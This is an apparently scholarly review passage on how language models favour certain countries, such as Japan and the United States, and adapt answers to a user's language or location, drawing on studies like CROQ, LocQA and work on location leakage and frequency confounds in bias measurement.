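According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, collecting more preference data does not remove the effect, because a larger sample only measures the raters' shared taste more precisely.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a related weakness in reward models. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots, and had 25 people judge each of a set of example replies. Reward models matched human ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed, even if the replies were of similar quality overall. A question about dances could easily divide raters this way, because some people will prefer an answer about Peru and others one about Japan, and a single score can't represent both preferences.

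There is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but it concerns whole replies, which can be typical in their phrasing as well as their subject. To test whether this preference contributes to the over-mention of a few countries, someone would have to show raters two equally well-written answers, one about Japanese dances and one about Ghanaian dances, and see which they prefer.

Raters' taste also can't explain all the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a 70-billion-parameter model's poems differed from one another at each stage of training. The score fell from 45% for the base model to 21% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after preference training. The largest drop came before preference training began, as with the countries in OLMo. Some of the base model's variety may have been unwanted rambling.

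### How a narrow lead could grow

This kind of sharpening never changes the order of the answers to a single question. If the United States is more likely than Japan before training, it stays more likely afterwards. Japan overtakes the United States in several of the models CROQ compares, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B, which may seem to rule out sharpening as the cause.

It isn't, because the totals combine many questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two types of question:

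- On a quarter of the questions, a base model gives the United States 80%, Japan 5% and five other countries 3% each.
- On the remaining three quarters, it gives Japan 20%, the United States 10% and 35 other countries 2% each.

Overall, the United States gets 28% of the answers and Japan gets 16%. With γ = 2, the United States rises to 36% and Japan to 47%. A country gains far more from being the slight favourite on many questions than from already dominating a few.

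CROQ's results by topic suggest that Japan's lead could be of this broad kind. Among the foreign countries that the eight chatbots named, Japan ranks first or second in nine of the 11 topics, and third and fourth in the other two, politics and history. Other countries are prominent in one area, such as Greece in beliefs, France in history and South Korea in media. These rankings come from finished models, so they can't show whether Japan already had a slight lead before post-training. To check that, researchers would need the base models' probabilities for each question.

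The example also helps explain the apparent conflict over preference training, which narrowed the poems but not the choice of countries in OLMo. Zhang and colleagues compared several answers to the same prompt, while CROQ collects one answer to each of 1,320 questions. A model that always names Japan when asked the question about dances, and Egypt when asked the one about rivers, never varies its answer to either question, but its totals can still look balanced. An audit that asks each question only once can't detect this lack of variety.

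### Getting the variety back

Changing the prompt to restore variety tests why a model keeps giving the same answer. If the model knows many answers and training has only made it favour one, a different prompt should bring out the others, but no prompt will if the model never learned them.

The paper Verbalized Sampling, by Zhang and colleagues, tests a technique of the same name that prompts a model for several answers and the probability of each. In one test, the researchers asked models to name a US state. Models giving one answer at a time kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. The researchers used KL divergence to compare each state's share of the answers with its share of state-name mentions in RedPajama, a public collection of about 900 million web documents. A divergence of 0 means the shares are identical. For Claude Sonnet 4, the divergence was 16.2 when the model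 named one state at a time, 0.44 when it listed all the states, and 0.12 when it also gave probabilities. The first figure is probably so high because many states never came up.

The close match suggests that the model still contains information about how common each state is in web text. It could instead have estimated the probabilities from other information, such as the states' populations, since people write more about large states. The test doesn't separate these possibilities. Either way, the model can name all 50 states, so a lack of information about the others doesn't explain why it keeps choosing California.

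In a broader test with 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, the researchers collected 100 answers per question with each method. Asking for one answer at a time produced 10% of the correct answers on average. Asking for a list produced 64%, and also asking for probabilities raised this only to 67%, so most of the gain seems to come from the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) gives more reason to doubt that the probabilities help. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when the prompt simply asked for all of them, compared with 78% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

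These results suggest that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain narrow answers, at least for things that models know well. They don't apply to the 65 cultures for which OLMo-7B hadn't memorised a single garment. Returning to the frequencies of web text isn't necessarily fairer either, because a list gives every state equal weight, whereas the probabilities bring back the web's bias towards California.

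*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested several other methods on 105 questions that ask for people in various professions, such as writers or singers. For each method, the model gave three replies of ten names each. The researchers calculated the normalised entropy of the 30 people's nationalities, ethnicities and regions, and averaged the three values.

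| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Three differently worded English prompts | 0.315 | 0.311 |
| The same at temperature 1.3 | 0.344 | 0.357 |
| Asking the model to be diverse | 0.370 | 0.341 |
| Cultural cues in English | 0.360 | 0.377 |
| Cultural cues in English, Chinese and Japanese | 0.415 | 0.402 |

The cues are short statements such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant", and the last method also translates the question. Raising the temperature helps only a little. This would be expected if training has made a few countries much more probable than the others, because they would still be drawn most of the time at a moderately higher temperature.

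Multilingual prompting has the highest scores in the table, but it is weak evidence about the cause. A prompt in Japanese for a Japanese-speaking assistant tends to bring up Japanese people, so the entropy rises almost automatically. Mentions of Ghana don't increase unless someone adds a Ghanaian prompt. This set of languages would probably make the over-mention of Japan worse.

### One habit in many languages

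If a multilingual model represents the idea of a traditional dance in much the same way in Greek and Korean, a preference for Japan that it learned from English text could appear in both languages. This would explain why mostly the same foreign countries lead in almost every language in CROQ.

In Basque outputs, the most-mentioned foreign countries are the United States (144 mentions) and Japan (132), each with about twice as many as China. Basque makes up only about 0.03% of web text, so a model probably didn't learn this ranking from Basque pages alone, although the ranking in those pages may well be similar.

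However, the English preference for Japan doesn't fully carry over to other languages. Japan leads in English, but the United States is ahead in Korean, and in Amharic the United States has about two and a half times as many mentions as Japan.

In preliminary tests for the multilingual prompting study, Wang and colleagues found that changing only the language of the prompt, without a cultural cue, did not make the answers more diverse. This fits the idea of shared knowledge, but not CROQ's finding that the language of the question has a large effect on which countries models name. The type of question may explain the difference. Goethals and Rhue also asked models to name people, and the most famous names hardly changed between languages. But some knowledge is easier for a model to use in the language it belongs to. When Wang and colleagues checked samples of the Chinese names, 88% of those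 from Chinese prompts belonged to a real person in the right profession, compared with 73% of those from English prompts.

Fine-tuning data could produce the same list of countries across languages even without shared representations. If a developer translates one set of example replies into many languages, every language gets the same examples. Training on replies written by other models could also spread favourites between companies. The Apertus team used such replies in its preference data, and shared preference data may also explain the repeated names that Hamilton and Mimno found in stories.

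Jiang and colleagues found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, and that this effect is stronger than the repetition within each model. Shared fine-tuning data would explain this, but so would similar web text or raters with similar tastes.

Researchers could test the two explanations separately. Faisal and Anastasopoulos located the units inside a model that respond most strongly to a country. Researchers could find these units for Japan using English prompts, suppress them, and count how often the model still names Japan in Greek. A similar drop in both languages would be good evidence that the languages share these units. To test the effect of the data, a developer could fine-tune a base model on English replies alone and see whether its Greek answers also shift towards Japan. Researchers can't test either explanation with CROQ's results, which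 compare training stages only in English.

### What remains unexplained about Japan

Post-training increases mentions of Japan in every model that CROQ compares, but it isn't clear why Japan benefits and not Italy or India. In the base versions of the eight models in the table, India averaged 146 mentions and Japan 148. After post-training, India fell to 92 and Japan rose to 341. If sharpening alone caused this, Japan must have been the slight favourite on many more questions than India, but the published totals can't show whether it was.

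Another obvious possible explanation is the content of the fine-tuning data. The people or models that write example replies may avoid defaulting to the United States and choose Japan as a familiar foreign country. This is speculation, but it would fit the Qwen models, where Japan gains and the United States loses. It fits Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B poorly, because the United States gains most in those models.

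Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't count the countries in any fine-tuning data, though they recommend examining it. OLMo is the best model to start with because its developers publish their data. A researcher could count the replies about Japan, remove them, fine-tune the base model again and repeat the CROQ questions with the same prompt throughout. If Japan still came first, the preference would have to come from pretraining or from the wording of the questions. If another country came first, the fine-tuning examples probably caused the preference for Japan.

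## Adapting to the user's language and location

Models name countries where the question's language is official much more often than they name Japan, which stands out among foreign countries. This can be appropriate, since someone in Jakarta who asks in Indonesian when the tax year ends needs Indonesia's date. Localisation, or fitting an answer to the user's location, helps when the right answer depends on location and the model has good evidence of where the user is. Without that evidence, localisation is a crude guess, and when the question has nothing to do with location, even a correct guess can make the answer worse.

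In implicit localisation, the model infers the user's location from the language of the prompt alone. In explicit localisation, the prompt states the location, for example with "I live in Turkey".

### Four hard cases

A Peruvian who asks in Spanish about the national currency needs an answer about the sol. But people also speak Spanish in Mexico and Spain, so the model may tell her about the Mexican peso. The same wrong guess does less harm if she asks for a traditional dish, because she can still use a Mexican recipe.

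A user in India who writes in English gives the model almost no evidence of where they are. If the model defaults to American facts, it will give them the wrong voltage, emergency number and currency.

A model can infer a Basque speaker's region fairly reliably. But the region shouldn't affect the answer to a question about the most important events in world history, and an answer full of Basque and Spanish events would be a poor one.

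A Swahili speaker's language is strong evidence for the wrong place if she lives in London. Her tax year ends on 5 April, while Kenya's ends on 31 December. If she asks for a dinner recipe, she may want a Kenyan dish or one whose ingredients she can buy nearby. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) compared answers in six languages, including Swahili, and found that even answers to general requests for advice differed culturally depending on the language.

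A user's language can be a poor guide to their country. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Luxembourg, which has three official languages but uses French for legislation. A Luxembourger may therefore ask a legal question in French, and an answer based on the law of France would be wrong.

### Whose facts models give

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested which country's facts models give when a question doesn't mention a country. Its dataset, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers differ between countries, such as the retirement age, the emergency phone number and the name of the first president. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and found the answers for the countries where people speak each language. This gave 49 combinations of language and country, and 2,156 answers. The researchers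 put each question to 32 models once per language. Unlike the prompts in CROQ, theirs did not include an instruction to choose a place.

The main score measures how far a model leans towards American facts:

*B*_US = (share of responses that include the US answer) − (share of correct local answers that match the US answer)

The expected rate of US answers is subtracted from the observed rate because countries can share a fact. LocQA lists 21 as the legal drinking age in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers 21 in Indonesian may be correct. Across the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses, compared with an expected 26%. The difference was close to zero for Falcon 3 and reached 0.42 for Grok 4.

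In most of these cases the model also gave the local answer. On average, 17.5% of responses added the US answer to a correct local one. In another 8.7%, the model chose, from several valid local answers, one that was also true of the United States, such as giving 911 as the emergency number when asked in Spanish. In 6.5%, the model gave the US answer instead of the local one. For example, it answered a French question about when the constitution was signed with the date of the US Constitution.

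The replacements are the clearest failures, while the additions are harder to judge. For example, when asked in Korean for the international dialling code, one model replied that it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. This is a sensible reply to someone whose location is unknown, but it raises *B*_US.

The score also tends to rise with the number of answers a model lists. LocQA includes the United States among its 20 Spanish-speaking countries, so a response that correctly answered for all 20 would always include the US answer. But the expected share assumes one country per response, so this complete response would look heavily biased. Mor-Lan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the increase in the number of answers after post-training and the increase in *B*_US. They conclude that models add variety by adding the United States.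 They may be right, but their judge checked only for the US answer and the answers of countries linked to the question's language. It would have ignored the Japanese code in the Korean reply, so LocQA can't show whether models add the United States more often than Japan.

A model can also lower its score by asking where the user is. The judge found no usable answer in 18.2% of responses, which include refusals and off-topic replies as well as cautious ones. The share ranged from 5% to 51% across models.

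A second score compares countries that share a language by dividing each country's share of the matches in the responses by its expected share. In Spanish, models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and neglected Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Scores generally rose with a country's number of speakers, but only by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase.

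Peru is in neither of the Spanish groups. India isn't even in the English part of LocQA, probably because the dataset targets countries with at least a million native speakers, and most Indians who use English learned it as a second language. A model that answered perfectly for India would get credit only where India's facts match another country's.

The lean towards the United States was strongest for questions about the state, where the US answer appeared in 41% of responses instead of the expected 10%. It was weak for leisure and culture, at 38% instead of 31%. That category has only three questions, about football World Cups, family size and the retirement age, and none about topics like dances or food. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the prominence of the United States in CROQ.

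LocQA also compares base and post-trained models, and gives both the same three sample questions, on arithmetic, oceans and planets. This avoids the difference in prompts that makes CROQ's comparison hard to interpret. Post-training raised *B*_US in every model family but generally made models treat countries that share a language more evenly. Longer lists of answers would produce both effects.

### What changes when the user states the place

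A model can give a wrong answer by default even when it has the right fact. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan.

To measure this difference, the researchers varied two things: whether the prompt was in English or a local language, and whether it began with a statement such as "I live in Russia". The local languages were Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Seven models chose between a local and an American option in questions about names, cities, customs and everyday life. The researchers then calculated

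gap = accuracy in English with the country stated − accuracy in the local language with no country stated

The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya-8B, a small multilingual model. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 37 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Some of the tasks exaggerate how poor the models' defaults are. One asks "In which city am I most likely to live?", and without a stated country GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions, which is reasonable with so little information about the user. The comparison also changes both the language and the stated country, so part of the gap may arise because the models perform better in English.

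*CULEMO*, a 2025 benchmark of emotions across cultures, avoids the second problem by comparing prompts in the same language with and without the country. Naming the country raised GPT-4's accuracy by one percentage point in Spanish but 21 in Hindi. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) found a similar benefit for cultural values. Naming a country in the instructions moved seven of eight models closer to that country's expected values, although models had trouble with Japan and China.

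A prompt doesn't always have to state the user's country in full. Veselovsky and colleagues found that starting the prompt with a single word such as "borscht" or "lira" greatly reduced the gap. But models don't always use the clues they recognise. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations in which the user revealed a country indirectly, for instance by mentioning a French shop, and then asked for a measurement or a price from a picture. With two clues, models identified the country almost perfectly when asked to, yet often answered in the wrong unit or currency. Telling them to work out the user's background first largely closed this gap between recognising and using the clues for the bigger models.

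### More local, more alike

One drawback of stating the country is that a model's open-ended writing becomes less varied. Veselovsky and colleagues gave models 24 prompts, including a recipe for a local dish, a story about a boy and his kite, and an explanation of gravity. They collected 30 answers to each prompt with and without a stated country and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o.

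GPT-4o, which compared pairs of answers, also judged them more stereotyped when the country was stated. For Gemma's Turkish answers, the stereotyping score rose from 0.3% with language alone to 22% with the country stated. Much of this increase may come from how little culture the language-only answers contained. For example, a story about a boy and a kite that could take place anywhere can't stereotype Turkey. GPT-4o rated the answers with a stated country as more faithful to the culture in all five languages, but no one from these cultures rated them.

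Naming a country can also lead a model to give advice based on an outdated picture of it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage and compared the advice with national survey answers. Averaged over ten countries, the advice was more individualist than the surveys predicted. For Japan, it was less individualist than predicted, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to old stereotypes of a group-minded society. The comparison is rough because other language models scored the advice, and their five-point scale may not match the survey's.

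### Steering a model from the inside

Veselovsky and colleagues also tried to localise answers without mentioning the country in the prompt. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over prompts that stated the country and subtracted the average over the same prompts without it. The result is a steering vector *v*, which they added while the model wrote its answer:

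*h*_new = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the model's own list of numbers at that layer, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The method worked best in the later-middle layers of Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the country, first with two options per question and then with five.

| Country | Two options: language only | Steered | Country stated | Five options: language only | Steered | Country stated |
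|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 | 42 | 72 | 86 |
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 | 23 | 31 | 86 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 | 29 | 54 | 91 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 | 29 | 53 | 84 |

Guessing would give 50% with two options and 20% with five, so the language alone helped this model very little. Steering recovered much of the benefit of stating the country, except for France. These results come from the best settings the researchers found. In open-ended writing, the steered answers were more varied than those with a stated country. GPT-4o also rated them less stereotyped in every language but French, and more faithful to the culture in every language but Turkish.

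Answers to "Can you describe me a traditional dance?" suggest how imprecise the method can be. The French vector produced the cancan and the Russian one the khorovod, a circle dance. But the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the model placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and the Bangladeshi one produced a classical dance from southern India. These are single examples, but the last two dances came from roughly the right part of the world and the wrong country.

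With steering, developers also still need to know where the user is, so that they can choose between a Peruvian and a Mexican vector, for example. The researchers tested a "universal" vector, averaged over the other countries, that pushes answers towards the culture of the prompt's language. It helped somewhat, but Spanish and English are each spoken in many cultures, so it isn't clear which one the vector would push towards.

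### Language skill and local knowledge

If a model does worse in Greek than in English on questions about Greece, it may have less access to that knowledge in Greek, or it may just be less proficient in Greek. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate these two explanations using 79 models and 13 languages, with each language paired with one locale. They asked two kinds of multiple-choice questions, general ones and ones that require local knowledge, each in both English and the local language.

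The two sets of questions aren't equally hard, so the researchers didn't compare raw scores. They used a model from educational testing in which the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *b* is the difficulty of the question and *θ* is the language model's ability in a given language on a given kind of question. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (*θ*_local − *θ*_English on local questions) − (*θ*_local − *θ*_English on general questions)

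The second bracket estimates the effect of language skill. Subtracting it should leave the advantage of asking about a place in its own language. The table gives the averages, with languages grouped by how much data exists for them, from least to most.

| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
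| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Suppose a model answers a general question correctly 70% of the time in English. A gap of −1.22 means that it would answer the same question correctly only 41% of the time in Telugu or Nepali. On a local question that it also gets right 70% of the time in English, it would be right 64% of the time in those two languages. The model still does better in English, but by much less, so the knowledge gap is positive. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

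The result depends on the assumption that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. The general questions come from a translated benchmark, while the researchers took the local ones from regional sources and translated them into English. If questions are a little easier in their original wording, or if the originals were in the training data, models will score higher in English on the general questions and in the local language on the local ones. Both effects would make the knowledge gap positive even if models had the same knowledge in every language. Native speakers checked the English translations, which reduces the problem with wording but not the one with training data. A set of general questions originally written in Telugu or Greek would be a useful control.

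A model's origin and further training also affect the results. Chinese models had an average knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic all answered local questions better in that language than in English. In Greek and Polish, their knowledge gap was larger than that of general models, but in Persian and Arabic it was slightly smaller.

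Every local question in this study named the country, so the results don't show which country a model would default to if none were named. But they suggest that translating prompts into English before answering them, a common way to improve quality, may lose some local knowledge.

### Locations that the answer doesn't need

The software around a chatbot's model can supply the user's location, so the model doesn't have to infer it from language. According to DuckDuckGo, its chat service passes on the date, time zone and preferred system of units, and adds the user's approximate city only if the user turns that setting on. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes a similar use of approximate location for features such as local search.

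A model that is given a user's location may use it when nothing in the prompt calls for it. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this location leakage. They combined 100 open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor involving time", with each of 193 countries, for 19,300 answers per condition. The country appeared in a short user profile before the prompt, in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model), or in both. When told that the user was in Kiribati, Qwen3-8B compared time to a tide in Kiribati.

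The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned the supplied country. Without a location, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model.

| Model | User profile | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

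The increase is large, but the system prompt probably contributed to it, because it also included an instruction to "avoid being generic". Models can easily follow that instruction by adding a local reference.

The low baseline of 0.04% also doesn't rule out that Llama had default countries. It represents eight answers, and by Col and Chan's definition an answer counts only if it mentions the one country assigned to that run, so an answer about Japan in the run for Peru doesn't count. If Llama named countries regardless of the assignment, about one mention in 193 would match by chance, so eight matches suggest roughly 1,500 mentions, in up to 8% of the answers.

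Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama's rate was then 0.48% with the profile, 2.23% with the system prompt and 2.86% with both. Col and Chan conclude that the profile's format alone encourages geographic references. Some answers treat the word as a place, including one about "Unknown locals". But the program searched these answers for the word "Unknown", which can appear in a story for other reasons. The baseline counts country names, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. A fair comparison would also count "unknown" in the answers without a profile.

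String matching can miss real mentions of a country and count false ones. The program searches for the country's name, or any word in it longer than three letters. An answer that mentions only Bishkek wouldn't count for Kyrgyzstan, although Col and Chan use such a sentence as an example of leakage. They also cut answers to 500 characters, which removes later mentions. Depending on how the program treats capital letters, "islands" could count for the Solomon Islands and "united" for the United Kingdom. Col and Chan describe their rates as a conservative lower bound, but false matches could push them up. These matches might also contribute to the high rates for Oceania, where several countries have "Islands" in their names.

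### Attempts to stop the leakage

Col and Chan tried to train Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to ignore location by fine-tuning them on examples that paired the same neutral answer with all 193 countries. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters. Llama's leakage fell from 13.74% to 13.56%, and Qwen's rose from 12.80% to 12.88%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't support the paper's remark that Qwen resisted the training.

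The researchers conclude that light training after pretraining can't remove the bias, but their results show only that this method failed. Other kinds of post-training clearly can change which countries a model names, as the comparisons of base and final models in CROQ show. The examples also taught the models to ignore location every time, which would be wrong for a question about taxes, where the answer depends on location. Training on both questions where location matters and questions where it doesn't might work better, but Col and Chan didn't test that.

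A simpler remedy is to leave the location out unless the question needs it. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) recommends using personal information only when it meaningfully improves the response, which requires a person or program to decide when it does. *MAPLE* (2026) instead supplies location during pretraining, using geographic labels on news text, and warns that careless use could reinforce coarse stereotypes.

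### Telling adaptation from default

When a user asks a question in Swahili and the model answers about Kenya, the answer could reflect a good inference about the user's location, an association with the language, or a fixed default. To tell these apart, an auditor can state the user's location in the prompt and vary it separately from the language. The auditor also needs some questions whose answers depend on location and some whose answers don't.

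For the Swahili speaker in London, an auditor would ask each question in Swahili and in English, giving the location as London and then as Nairobi in each language. The auditor could ask when the tax year ends and ask for a metaphor about time. The table shows whether the answers reflect a different country when the language or location changes.

| Behaviour | Tax year: change London to Nairobi | Tax year: change Swahili to English | Metaphor: change London to Nairobi |
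|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Language habit | Stays the same | Changes | Stays the same |
| Fixed default | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Location leakage | Changes | Stays the same | Changes |

Real models will show mixtures of these, and the auditor needs repeated answers for each combination to tell a pattern from chance. They also have to check that the tax date is correct, because an answer can change with the location and still be wrong.

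Jeripity Venkata's study of advice comes close to this design. It compares prompts in English and in the user's language while keeping the stated country the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave less individualist advice in the user's language, by 0.14 points on the five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more individualist advice, also by 0.14. GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 wasn't statistically significant, but it is too close in size to the others to show that language has no effect on that model. The study can't detect leakage because it never pairs a language with an unexpected country, such as Swahili with Britain, and culture plausibly matters in all its dilemmas.

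In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the language and country of questions separately and compared the paths they took inside a model. The paths overlapped more for questions about different countries in the same language than for questions about the same country in different languages. This is a reason to expect language to keep some influence even when the user states a location, although similar processing may not produce similar answers.

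When a Basque speaker asks about world history, neither the language nor the speaker's location should change which events the answer includes. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* similarly allows localisation to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. By that standard, it is a problem if a model credits Popov with a role in inventing radio much more often in Russian than in other languages. But some correct answers, such as the date taxes are due, depend on location, so applying the standard still requires deciding when place matters.

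For some questions, it isn't clear whether the answer should follow the user's language or location. If the woman in London asks about traditional dances, an answer about morris dancing isn't clearly better than one about a Kenyan dance. The test can show which of the two has more influence on the answer, but not which should have more.

When the user states no location, the auditor can vary only the language, and the test can't distinguish a sound inference about the user's location from a default assumption. If an Indian user asks in English when the tax year ends, a good response would ask where the user lives or give the dates for several countries, including India.

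## Naming a country often and judging it favourably

A model can name a country often or rarely, portray it favourably or unfavourably, and describe it accurately or inaccurately, which makes eight combinations. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Mentions | Portrayal | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Favourable | Many answers praise Japanese food and describe the dishes correctly | Many answers praise French food and credit France with paella |
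| Frequent | Unfavourable | Many stories set in Ukraine are about the war and get its history right | Many stories set in Colombia are about drug cartels and describe Medellín as if it were still 1991 |
| Rare | Favourable | The few answers about Georgia praise its wine and get the details right | The few answers about Bhutan call it the world's happiest country, which surveys don't support |
| Rare | Unfavourable | The few answers about Chad describe its poverty and get the figures right | The few answers about Botswana describe a civil war that never happened |

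A count of mentions only separates the top two rows from the bottom two. The topic of a text is also only a rough guide to its valence (how favourably it treats a country), because a story about the war can portray Ukrainians as admirable.

A model can be accurate about places and still judge some of them unfairly. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models, all now long outdated, to rate places around the world from 0.0 to 9.9 on various topics. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings for average temperature had a rank correlation of 0.89 with measured temperatures. But the model also tended to rate people in poorer places as less intelligent. Its ratings for residents' intelligence had a correlation of 0.70 with infant survival, which the researchers used as a stand-in for living conditions.

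### Ninety crime stories against fifteen

Suppose a model writes 10,000 stories and names country A in 900 and country B in 60. Some of these stories connect the country they name with crime.

| Country | Stories that name it | Crime stories | Crime stories per mention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| B | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16% to 37% |

By raw counts, A looks six times worse than B. Per mention, B looks two and a half times worse than A. The two results are compatible because

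crime stories = mentions × crime stories per mention

and A's 15-fold lead in mentions outweighs its lower rate. If the developer cut A's mentions to 60 and kept the same mix of plots, A would have only six crime stories, although the model would portray it exactly as before.

The raw count still matters for some purposes, because someone who read all 10,000 stories would come across far more criminals from A. But they would also read 810 stories about A without any crime, and only 45 such stories about B, so the rate is the better measure of how the model portrays each country. Judging whether 25% is unfair requires a further comparison, for example with stories that people write about B.

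The last column of the table shows how uncertain the rates are. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Its width depends mostly on the standard error,

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of mentions. Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many mentions. The intervals for A and B don't overlap, so there is good evidence that B's rate is higher, but B's true rate could be 16% or more than twice that. Measuring it as precisely as A's would take about 1,900 mentions of B. At 60 mentions per 10,000 stories, that means more than 300,000 stories.

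Many countries would come up even less often than B. If a model names a country six times, twice in connection with crime, the interval runs from about 10% to 70%. If 50 countries had six mentions each and all had a true rate of 10%, about six would have a measured rate of at least 33% by chance alone, and about 27 would have a measured rate of zero. A ranking by rate will therefore tend to have rarely named countries at both ends, even if the true rate is the same for every country.

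These calculations also assume the stories are independent. If the model reuses one plot about a smuggler whenever it names B, the interval is too narrow, because the 15 crime stories are much weaker evidence than 15 independent ones would be.

### Keeping frequency out of the score

An auditor can check for leakage by randomly shuffling the crime labels among the stories, which removes any real connection between country and crime. With raw counts, A would still have about 15 times as many crime stories as B, so the score would mostly reflect how often the model names each country. The rates per mention would be about equal, as they should.

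Researchers used a similar check on word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. A common bias test measures whether one group's names lie closer than another's to pleasant or unpleasant words. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, found that such scores varied with a word's frequency even after they randomly shuffled the words in the text. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) reports that changing how common certain words were, while leaving their associations unchanged, shifted estimates of gender, ethnicity and affluence bias.

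This distortion can be mistaken for a real social finding. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, applied the embedding test to tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. Areas with more negative scores for Black names showed more anti-Black bias in a reaction-time test, with a correlation of 0.23. After they adjusted for how common Black names were in the tweets, the association fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones, so Black names scored as more negative where few Black people lived and the names seldom appeared in tweets.

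With generated text, the simplest precaution is to request the same number of texts about each country. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories. That way, a country's result isn't less certain just because the model rarely names it. But 50 stories is still a small sample. If 12 of them were about crime, the interval would run from 14% to 37%, about as wide as the one for B. The study also scored the stories with a sentiment model that was trained on tweets and couldn't process a full story. Even a good sentiment score would measure a story's mood, and a sad story about Ghana isn't necessarily unfavourable to Ghana.

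Generating the same number of texts about each country doesn't change how often each country appeared in the training data. A model may describe a country badly because its training text about that country was hostile or because there was very little of it, and an auditor can't tell which from equal samples of output.

### Changing only the country's name

Stories about two countries differ in plot and wording, so it's hard to tell whether the country's name caused a difference in tone. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) avoids this problem by putting every country into the same sentences. In one, country X publishes an ambitious policy plan but can't support its funding claims when partners ask for proof. The model has to label X's action as credible or not credible, and the correct label is "not credible" whether X is Sweden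 or Algeria.

The researchers tested 16 models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere on 228 countries and territories, using four tasks: judging credibility, sentiment, the seriousness of a breach of international law, and the urgency of a humanitarian crisis. They also covered 984 politicians and 1,200 companies. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. The researchers ran the models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four versions of each prompt. This produced 1.9 billion data points, of which about 177 million concern countries.

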